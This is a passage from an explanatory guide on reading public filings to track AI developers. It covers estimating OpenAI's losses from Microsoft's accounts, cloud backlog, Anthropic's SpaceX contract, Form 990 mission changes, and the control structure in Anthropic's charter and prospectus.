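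EDGAR's full-text search finds most of these passages, but searching for the developer's legal name helps. Microsoft's notes referred to "OpenAI Global, LLC" until October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group PBC. Searching for "OpenAI" alone brings up many companies that merely mention ChatGPT. Some relevant filings don't contain the developer's name at all, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose that a single customer provided 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

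### How the equity method works

A company that can influence another without controlling it, usually by owning 20% to 50%, must normally use the equity method. It books its share of the other company's profit or loss as its own. An invented example shows the steps:

1. An investor pays $3 billion for 30% of a new company, and other owners put in $7 billion. The investor records an asset of $3 billion.
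2. The company loses $4 billion in its first year. The investor books 30% of that, $1.2 billion, as a loss and lowers the value of its asset to $1.8 billion.
3. The company then sells new shares to other people for $24 billion, which cuts the investor's stake to 27%. The company's net assets are now $30 billion, made up of the $6 billion left after the loss and the new money. The investor's 27% of that is $8.1 billion, so it raises the value of its asset by $6.3 billion and books the increase as a "dilution gain".
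4. If losses ever reduce the asset to zero, the investor normally stops booking them, unless it has promised the company more money.

An outsider who sees only the $1.2 billion loss in step 2 can divide it by 30% to get the company's $4 billion loss. This calculation doesn't work in step 3, because the investor books a large gain even though the company has earned nothing and the investor has received no cash.

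### OpenAI's loss from July to September 2025

According to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, losses on OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Calcbench's *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* gives the same loss before tax as $4.1 billion. There are also two candidates for the stake. Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 that it held about 27% after OpenAI's recapitalisation, the reorganisation of who owns what in the business, and that it had held 32.5% before, leaving aside OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The two losses and two stakes give four estimates of OpenAI's loss for the quarter:

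| Microsoft's loss | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The most defensible estimate of OpenAI's loss for the quarter is $12.6 billion. The $3.1 billion figure is smaller than the $4.1 billion figure because the loss lowered Microsoft's tax bill by about a quarter of its amount, and that saving has nothing to do with how much OpenAI lost. The 27% stake dates from the recapitalisation, four weeks after the quarter ended. If the recent funding rounds had already diluted Microsoft during the quarter, its share was between the two percentages, and OpenAI's loss was between $12.6 billion and $15.2 billion.

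Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* gave a different figure, taken from The Register, that matches the after-tax loss divided by the later stake. The result is fairly close to $12.6 billion only because the two mistakes partly offset each other.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, confirmed part of the calculation on the earnings call (transcript in Microsoft, 2025). Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, said the $4.1 billion was too far above earlier quarters to be just Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. Hood replied that the increase was "all due to our percentage of losses", and that the new agreement with OpenAI had not affected the quarter. This rules out an accounting change as the explanation and supports using the earlier stake. Hood did not give the percentage or say what kind of losses OpenAI had made.

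Those two gaps could make all four estimates badly wrong. OpenAI's loss may include charges that have little to do with running the business, like the $72.4 billion that Anthropic recorded on its convertible notes. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of that year, and that more than half of the loss came from revaluing investors' rights to convert into shares. If something similar happened in the third quarter, the cost of building and running OpenAI's models exceeded its revenue by much less than $12.6 billion.

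The percentage could also be wrong. Before the recapitalisation, OpenAI's investors had capped returns and an agreed order of payment, so Microsoft's share of a loss did not have to equal its share of ownership. Companies with such agreements often calculate each investor's share of a loss as the drop in what it would receive if the business closed and paid everyone out at book value. Press reports in 2023 described Microsoft as entitled to 49% of profits at one stage of the arrangement. If Microsoft had also absorbed 49% of the losses, OpenAI's loss for the quarter would have been $8.4 billion, below every figure in the table.

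Tax is a smaller problem for this quarter because the owners of a US limited liability company (LLC) usually pay the tax on its profits themselves. OpenAI's business is now a corporation, so anyone estimating its later losses should specify whether the figure is before or after OpenAI's own tax.

Microsoft may also have been close to the floor in step 4. It had paid $11.6 billion into OpenAI by September 2025 and had booked up to $8.8 billion of losses in the preceding 15 months. If it had reached the floor, it would have booked less than its full share of OpenAI's losses, and the estimate of OpenAI's loss would be too low.

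Microsoft's accounts are a more reliable guide to the growth of OpenAI's losses than to their size. Microsoft's pre-tax loss on OpenAI was $688 million in the same quarter of 2024, so it grew sixfold in a year. OpenAI's own loss grew by the same ratio, whichever percentage is right, provided Microsoft used about the same one both times.

### How Microsoft's figures changed

Microsoft did not disclose its losses on OpenAI before fiscal 2025, which began in July 2024. Even then, as Calcbench explains, it reported only a $683 million "other" loss that "primarily" reflected investments including OpenAI. Readers learned a year later that OpenAI accounted for all of it. For all of fiscal 2025, the "other" line was a loss of $4.7 billion. If that was also entirely from OpenAI, and Microsoft's stake was 32.5%, OpenAI lost about $14.5 billion that year. That is not much more than the estimate for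 the next three months alone.

The recapitalisation then turned the losses into a gain. These are the effects of OpenAI on Microsoft's net income, after tax, in the quarters since then and the one just before:

| Quarter to | Effect on Microsoft's net income |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | −$3.1 billion |
| December 2025 | +$7.6 billion |
| March 2026 | −$14 million |
| June 2026 | about +$0.5 billion |
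| September 2026 | +$207 million |

The December figure comes from a Microsoft (2026) earnings release, and the March figure from the release for the following quarter. The June figure is the difference between the profit Microsoft (2026) reported with OpenAI ($35.8 billion) and without it ($35.3 billion). The latest figure is in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release.

om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* reports a net gain of $5.9 billion for the nine months to March 2026, compared with a net loss of $2.7 billion a year earlier. The first three rows of the table add up to only $4.5 billion. Tax probably explains the difference, since taking about 24% off $5.9 billion leaves $4.5 billion, and the tax saving on the September 2025 loss was at a similar rate.

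Microsoft's gain was a dilution gain, which depends on the net assets behind its shares, as in step 3. Om.co instead attributes it to Microsoft marking its stake up to OpenAI's latest valuation, but the equity method doesn't work that way, and the gain was too small. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the October 2025 call that the company had "roughly 10Xed" its investment, which implies a stake worth more than $100 billion. A full revaluation would have produced a gain of about that size. Microsoft booked far less because OpenAI's net assets are a small fraction of its market value.

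Since October 2025, dividing Microsoft's reported gain or loss on OpenAI by its stake has given implausible results. The latest gain of $207 million, divided by 27%, would mean that OpenAI made a profit of about $0.8 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Gains from OpenAI selling more shares probably offset Microsoft's portion of OpenAI's losses. A reader would have to subtract those gains before dividing, which is possible only when Microsoft discloses them separately.

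Readers of these accounts can even mistake a gain for a loss. IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, described Microsoft's result from OpenAI for the June 2026 quarter as a write-down of about $600 million. Microsoft's profit was higher with OpenAI included, so it must have been a gain. The same report gives a gain of $5 billion for the full fiscal year, and the four quarters add up to that only if the June quarter is positive. The confusion may have come from Microsoft's tables, which show the adjustment needed to take OpenAI out of the results, so a gain appears in brackets, like a loss.

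### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

As the equity-method figures became harder to use, Microsoft began publishing a more direct figure, its revenue from OpenAI. This was $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, including OpenAI's payments under a revenue-sharing deal, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the quarter to September 2026, the revenue was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to the latest 10-Q (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

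These amounts are costs to OpenAI, and using them doesn't require guessing a percentage. OpenAI's reported revenue run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November is equivalent to about $12.5 billion a quarter. Its payments to this one supplier were about 80% of that later, presumably higher, quarterly revenue. OpenAI also buys capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon and pays staff, which is another reason to doubt that it made a profit.

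Microsoft does not split the $10 billion between computing and revenue sharing. Om.co puts the revenue share at 20% until 2030, up to a fixed cap. If the developer's quarterly sales were $12.5 billion or less, the revenue share would be at most $2.5 billion, leaving at least $7.5 billion for computing and other services.

OpenAI's unpaid bills allow a rough estimate of how much cash it paid Microsoft. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reading of the 10-Q, reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September. The debt grew by $1.2 billion while Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI, so if OpenAI paid nothing in advance, it paid about $8.8 billion in cash. The debt equals about 66 days of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI, which is not unusual between large companies, but it would be a warning sign if it kept growing faster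 than those sales.

Before Microsoft published these totals, outsiders could only work out limits on them. In its notes for the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft stated that no customer had provided more than 10% of its revenue, which was $82.9 billion. OpenAI therefore paid it less than $8.3 billion that quarter.

Analysts also tried to find OpenAI inside Microsoft's "AI business", which had a run rate of $37 billion in spring 2026. Om.co estimated from the number of subscribers that Microsoft's Copilot assistants made up no more than a quarter of it, and inferred from Microsoft's silence that OpenAI was the largest buyer of the rest. The guess was a good one. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported a later estimate based on the company's filings, and $24.1 billion is 65% of $37 billion. (That last comparison sets a full year's sales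 against a run rate, so it is only approximate.)

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its June 2026 listing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, under an agreement that could be ended on 90 days' notice. Anthropic did not publish its own prospectus until October, so for several months one of the best public figures on its computing costs came from a competitor's filing.

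Over 36 months the contract would be worth $45 billion. If Anthropic could give notice straight away, it would be committed to only three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. But under the terms described in its October filing, Anthropic can't give notice until after early 2027, so it is committed to more than that, though still much less than $45 billion. Adding the $45 billion to the $120.5 billion of SpaceX deals in that filing would almost certainly count this contract twice.

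The monthly payment is more informative than either total. It comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, which is 22% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. It may also make up a large part of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic blamed for its operating loss that quarter, but only if the company counted SpaceX's capacity as rented at short notice.

The contract makes xAI's finances harder to track. If SpaceX books the rent in its AI segment, the segment's revenue will include up to $15 billion a year from a rival laboratory, so a future profit there would be poor evidence that people are paying for Grok.

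### Backlog, and the customer inside it

Backlog, formally called "remaining performance obligations" in US accounts, is contracted revenue for goods and services that the supplier has not yet delivered. It is stricter than the totals in press releases because it includes only what a customer is bound to buy. A contract that the customer can leave without penalty on 90 days' notice, for example, normally adds about 90 days of sales. Some suppliers also publish a looser figure. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, publishes one that includes other amounts it expects to earn under signed contracts.

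Backlog's weakness is that one customer can account for much of it without being named. The totals below are from autumn 2025, when AI orders began to dominate them.

| Supplier | Backlog | Large AI customers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $392 billion, 30 September | OpenAI, whose extra $250 billion came in October |
| Oracle | $455 billion, 31 August | OpenAI, for about $300 billion according to press reports |
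| CoreWeave | $55.6 billion, 30 September | OpenAI, with contracts of up to $22.4 billion |
| Google Cloud | about $155 billion, 30 September | Anthropic, which announced a much larger order in October |
| Amazon's cloud business | about $200 billion, 30 September | Anthropic, and OpenAI from November, for $38 billion |

Oracle's total had been $138 billion three months earlier. An increase of $317 billion in one quarter strongly suggests one or two very large new contracts, and the Wall Street Journal soon reported that most of the increase came from OpenAI.

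On Microsoft's October 2025 call, an analyst asked Hood about the risk of depending on a few customers. Hood answered that the backlog covered many products and "customers of all sizes", and that OpenAI was "a piece of that", but gave no share. By the next call, in January 2026, analysts were asking about OpenAI's 45% of the backlog, according to statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The backlog was then $625 billion, so OpenAI's part was about $281 billion. The other 55% had grown by 28% in a year, compared with 110% for the whole backlog.

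Microsoft's backlog had reached $677 billion by September 2026. About 30% of it, or roughly $203 billion, should become revenue within 12 months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 call. The timing matters when backlog serves as evidence about a developer, because an order for 2031 says little about how much computing it can use next year. (A later section deals with forecasts built on backlog.)

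A customer's own filing can identify it when the supplier's filing does not. Dividing Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and to Amazon by each supplier's backlog at about the same date gives a rough idea of how much that supplier depends on Anthropic.

None of this shows that the customer will be able to pay. Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook, quoted by Om.co, calculated that OpenAI had over $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon in spring 2026. That was about 46 times its annualised revenue at the time, which was about $25 billion. At November's run rate, the ratio would be about 23 if OpenAI had signed nothing more. Hood responded to this worry by saying that Microsoft installs chips only as contracts start, and can use them for other customers if one drops out. A supplier that has borrowed heavily to build for one client has less of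 this protection.

### Gains on Anthropic

In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic, and Alphabet booked $36.8 billion of gains on shareholdings, according to om.co. In the same three months, Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion.

The two investors could gain while Anthropic lost money because neither uses the equity method to account for its stake. US rules let a company carry unlisted shares at cost until somebody pays a different price for similar shares, and then revalue them. The gains therefore come in jumps when Anthropic raises money, and they reflect what new investors will pay for it rather than its profits.

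Other companies' accounts are also an unreliable guide to a private developer's valuation. Amazon invested partly through convertible notes, and it excludes gains on those from its profit until the notes become shares, so one quarter's gain can include increases from earlier quarters. Alphabet's figure covers all its holdings, including a stake in SpaceX. Om.co adds the two companies' figures together and attributes more than $50 billion to AI laboratories, but that amount is better read as an upper limit.

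Microsoft also gained $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026, according to IT之家, which notes that Microsoft does not update this figure every quarter. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its investors' gains and losses should mostly follow the share price.

### Avoiding counting one dollar twice

Om.co argues that the money Microsoft invests in OpenAI returns to Microsoft. OpenAI spends it on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft reports the spending as revenue and then also gains on its stake. The article compares this to Lucent, a telecoms manufacturer that lent customers money to buy its equipment in the 1990s and lost billions when those customers went bankrupt, but concedes that Microsoft holds shares rather than loans.

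Microsoft both invests in OpenAI and receives payments from it, but its new investment has become small relative to those payments. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the total it had paid into OpenAI rose by only $0.2 billion, from $11.6 billion to $11.8 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came to $24.1 billion for that fiscal year, so nearly all the money must have come from customers, other investors, lenders or savings. Some of those other investors are also suppliers, so it is worth comparing what each has recently invested with what OpenAI pays it.

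A few rules prevent most double counting:

- Count each transaction from one side only. The $10 billion that Microsoft received is the same $10 billion that OpenAI spent.
- Treat backlog, revenue and unpaid bills as stages of one contract. Adding Microsoft's current backlog to next year's revenue would count about $203 billion twice. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon are presumably in those companies' backlogs already, so the two should not be added either.
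- Look for subletting. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI. Where the same machines serve both contracts, use OpenAI's payment to measure what developers spend, and CoreWeave's purchases to measure how much equipment exists.
- Keep investments apart from sales. If a cloud company puts $1 billion into a developer that spends it all on the same company's cloud, the developer has raised $1 billion and bought $1 billion of computing. It has not had $2 billion to spend.
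- Leave revaluations out of both. Part of Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge on its notes is the same event as its investors' gains, seen from the other side.
- Check the period before adding anything. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, Oracle's in May and Anthropic's in December, and a nine-month total in a 10-Q already includes the quarter printed beside it.

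## Finding out who controls a developer and what its stated purpose is

Finding out who can dismiss a developer's chief executive, or what purpose its directors have a legal duty to pursue, requires documents other than its accounts. For a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation, part of the answer is in Form 990, the yearly tax return. For a company, the main source is the charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, which the company files with a state government. The charter sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the voting rights of each class.

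### Which parts of Form 990 to read

Form 990 has a twelve-page core and up to 16 schedules, and a tracker can skip most of them. The example below is OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The pay figures come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a free page that summarises the nonprofit's returns from 2016 to 2024.

| Question | Where to look | OpenAI's answer for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
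| What is the mission? | Part I, line 1; Part III, line 1 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| Where did the money come from? | Part I, lines 8–12; details in Part VIII | $4,433 in contributions, $686,838 from investments |
| How much went on grants, and to whom? | Part I, line 13; recipients in Schedule I | $7.6 million in total |
| Who earned what? | Part VII; Schedule J for the highest paid | $12,933 from the nonprofit itself, to its treasurer; the rest from related organisations |
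| Which other organisations belong to the group? | Part IV, lines 33–34; names in Schedule R | Several kinds of related entity |
| Did insiders do business with it? | Part IV, lines 25–28; details in Schedule L | No |
| Did an auditor check the accounts? | Part IV, line 12 | No |

Part VI, line 4, is also worth checking every year. The organisation must report there whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents, and it must describe any such changes in Schedule O.

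The return's pay section shows that in 2024 the eight directors other than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a total of $971,226, all from related organisations. OpenAI's businesses were therefore paying the people who oversaw them on the nonprofit's behalf. The return still lists eight of the nine board members as independent, because the IRS definition allows reasonable fees for serving on a board. Altman received $65,638 from related organisations. These figures come from payroll records and leave out any shares a person has not sold, so a small salary is poor evidence of how much someone stands to gain.

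The "no" on insider dealings covers only transactions with the nonprofit itself. If OpenAI's business bought services from a director's company, the deal would normally not appear on Schedule L, though a prospectus would have to disclose it if it was worth more than $120,000. ProPublica's summary flags insider transactions for 2016 and 2017, but the names and amounts are only in Schedule L of the full return.

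The returns do not reveal who gave the money either. A public charity reports its large donors to the IRS, but the public copy leaves out their names.

### OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.7 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $10.5 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $25.9 million |
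| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $31.0 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.4 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | $20.0 million |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $1.3 million | $18.8 million |
| 2023 | $5.0 million | $2.9 million | $22.7 million |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $7.8 million | $14.7 million |

Until 2018, OpenAI's nonprofit ran the laboratory itself, employing the researchers directly and paying some of them very well. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, received $1.9 million in 2016. In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors, and moved most of its staff and work there. The pay tables reflect this move. John Schulman, a senior researcher, earned $541,667 in 2018, all from the nonprofit. In 2019, he earned $216,667 from the nonprofit and $250,265 from a related organisation, and he was no longer listed after that.

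(The 2019 return also contains an oddity. The line for other salaries and wages is minus $1.3 million, and no employer has a negative payroll. The new company may have reimbursed the nonprofit for staff costs, but this is a guess.)

The nonprofit looked so small after that because its return left out the businesses it controlled, apart from their names and a few details in Schedule R.

Its stake in those businesses was also nearly invisible. In the 2024 return, OpenAI answered "no" to whether unlisted securities, investments related to its programmes, or other assets each made up 5% or more of its total assets. Total assets were $14.7 million, so the stake was recorded at less than about $733,000 under each of these headings, if at all. In October 2025, OpenAI valued the foundation's stake, by then about 26% of the business, at roughly $130 billion. Both figures can be correct because a founder's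 stake can stay in the accounts at what the founder paid for it, which may be close to zero, however valuable it becomes. Asset totals on a Form 990 are therefore useless for judging how much power a nonprofit has over a company.

OpenAI's 2018 return and its audited accounts for the same year reportedly differ by about $20 million. When a donor pays a conditional gift early, audited accounts treat the money as a liability until the charity meets the conditions. Something like this may explain the gap, because the liabilities on OpenAI's return rose from $3.4 million to $23.8 million during 2018 and fell to $0.3 million in 2019. But a short-term loan would also make liabilities rise and fall this way, and the similarity between the gap and the 2018 increase may be a coincidence. Readers can check Part XI of Schedule D, where a charity reconciles the revenue on its return with its audited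 revenue.

Nobody can make the same comparison for 2024, because OpenAI's nonprofit had no audit that year. California requires audits only from charities with revenue of at least $2 million, and the nonprofit's was $691,271.

Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, the last day of the extended deadline. The same deadline for the 2025 return was 16 November 2026. ProPublica had the 2024 return online by January, so the 2025 return may not be there in December, but readers can ask the foundation for a copy. The 2025 return will be the first to cover the October 2025 recapitalisation, and the balance sheet in Part X should show whether the foundation now carries its stake at close to its market value.

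### What the missing word "safely" proves

In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in all nine returns:

| Returns | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The promise to share plans and capabilities openly is gone |
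| 2020 | "As a whole" is gone |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence"; OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI |
| 2022–2023 | The AI is now to be one that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence, without any mention of safety or financial return |

The same month, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation about the loss of "safely". Ebrahim treated the loss as a sign of changing priorities, and OpenAI's new structure as a test of whether AI would serve society or shareholders.

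The deletion is weaker evidence than it first appears. "Safely" had been in only two returns, although the returns had mentioned "safe AI technology" in some form since 2016. The new sentence is almost word for word the mission in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018 that goes on to discuss safety at length. The old phrase is still used a few lines further down in the 2024 return, where OpenAI describes the work of its safety committee as part of building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

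Even so, OpenAI chose to replace a mission statement that mentioned safety with one that did not, and Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury. The return covers 2024, but it uses the name "OpenAI Foundation", which the nonprofit adopted in 2025, and Altman signed it 20 days after the recapitalisation. The wording is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to describe itself in late 2025 than of what it did in 2024. It cannot show that OpenAI did less safety work in either year.

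The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is arguably the more important change. OpenAI's business had just become a corporation whose directors are legally required to consider shareholders' financial interests.

The mission statement on a nonprofit's tax return has little legal force. Changing it does not amend the nonprofit's charter, and a court would look first at the charter and any agreements with state attorneys general.

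### Obtaining a charter from Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's free online search gives only basic details, such as a company's file number, formation date and registered agent. To get the charter itself, a researcher has to request it from the state or through a commercial agent and pay a fee per page. It is best to order every amendment, because comparing the versions shows what changed.

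Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained Anthropic's certificates this way and posted them online. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. In 2021 that purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, through the 2026 prospectus, refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

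The certificates also describe the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic created to hold the company to its purpose. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed reading of the September 2026 certificate. Common shareholders filled two of the board's seven seats, with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Voting preferred shareholders filled one, and the trust filled four.

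One of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. So while the seat was empty, the trust had a majority of the seats but not of the votes. Few people would have guessed this from Anthropic's public descriptions of the trust.

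The certificate also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops found nothing in it that let shareholders overrule the trust. Anthropic could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. But Anthropic had written in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The provision allowing this had to be in another document, most likely the trust agreement, which was secret.

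A charter often refers to private contracts in this way, and these contracts can matter more than the charter itself. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The same request to Delaware should produce the charter of OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI has announced that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. The charter is the place to confirm that power, at least until OpenAI publishes a prospectus.

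### What Anthropic's prospectus added

The secrecy around the trust ended four days after the Bilanz article, because a company that files a prospectus must attach its charter, bylaws and important contracts as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits. The charter and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5, and the trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and revenue targets.

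The prospectus describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
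| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The prospectus first disclosed the founders' 50.1% voting majority. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the founders would get extra votes. Anthropic was to issue the founders' share immediately before the offering closed, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November.

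The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion together. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. They can give most of that away, as they have pledged to do, and still keep their 50.1% of the votes, which issuing more shares to the public does not dilute. Their total voting power is slightly higher because they also vote their Class A shares. Rijo adds that two charities that own shares have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

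No single founder controls the 50.1% share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not a member of that company, so a tracker who counted founders from Anthropic's website would have got the voting group wrong. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, "It's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder."

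### Who wins if the founders and the trust disagree

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' power to the trust's as if both were percentages of one vote. The trust chooses most of the directors. The founders have enough votes to fill the remaining seats and decide most other shareholder votes, so public investors normally control neither.

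Suppose the trustees thought the chief executive was about to release a dangerous model. They could not forbid the release, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, but they could replace the directors they had chosen with people who shared their concern. The new directors, as a majority of the board, could stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. This would be slow compared with a product launch and would depend on the trust having filled all its seats.

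The founders cannot remove the trust's directors with their share alone. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If so, the employees' Class E shares, which look unimportant in the table, could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival, which makes Class E less independent than it sounds. The exact majorities are set out in the charter and the trust agreement, but most news coverage leaves them out.

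Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave. When the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The staggered terms make it harder for a new owner to replace the directors quickly.

Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Lichtenberg names four, with a fifth seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support this view. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four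 made a career in it. Paul Christiano, a trustee who did work in AI safety, left the trust in 2024.

The trust's power also weakens another check. KSL explains that it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

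### How binding a public benefit purpose is

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue to enforce this duty, and shareholders can sue only if they own enough stock. The threshold at a private company is 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic would have been worth billions of dollars. At a listed company, it is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, $2 million is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. The listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's purpose, although public investors have little say over the board.

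A Delaware PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. Anthropic (2026) has published such a report and promises one every year. The report measures progress towards five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust. It shows what the company considers success, but the company is assessing itself.

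A developer can also give up its status as a benefit corporation without announcing it. xAI was formed in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported that, according to Nevada records, xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. The change took about 15 months to become news.

The record shows that xAI no longer had the legal duties of a benefit corporation. It does not include a reason for the change, and it is not evidence that xAI behaved differently afterwards. Nevada's business search is free and lists each company's filings by date, so a tracker who had looked every few months could have found the change a year earlier. A tracker checking xAI's current obligations would now read the charter of its parent, SpaceX, which is an exhibit to SpaceX's prospectus.

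Since 2020, Delaware law has also let a PBC drop its public purpose by an ordinary majority of votes, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders alone hold an ordinary majority, so a reader of its charter should check whether removing the purpose also requires the consent of the trust or the employees.

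## Tracing political influence through lobbying and election reports

Developers try to influence the people who write the rules for AI, and some of that effort leaves a public record. In the United States, the main sources are quarterly lobbying reports (LD-2s) and election finance reports. Election finance reports show whether political advertising supported or opposed a candidate, but an LD-2 has no entry for whether the company supported or opposed a bill.

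### How to read an LD-2

A company with its own lobbyists reports its expenses on line 13, while an outside lobbying firm reports its income from one client on line 12. According to guidance from the U.S. House, a company must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter, and a firm must register once its income exceeds $3,500.

The form then has a separate page for each general issue area. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June has seven: computers (CPI), science (SCI), defence (DEF), health (HCR), consumer safety (CSP), energy (ENG) and labour (LBR). Each page lists specific issues, the parts of government contacted and the lobbyists involved. Anthropic put the same list of issues on its computer and science pages, so the number of times a bill appears is a poor measure of how hard the company worked on it.

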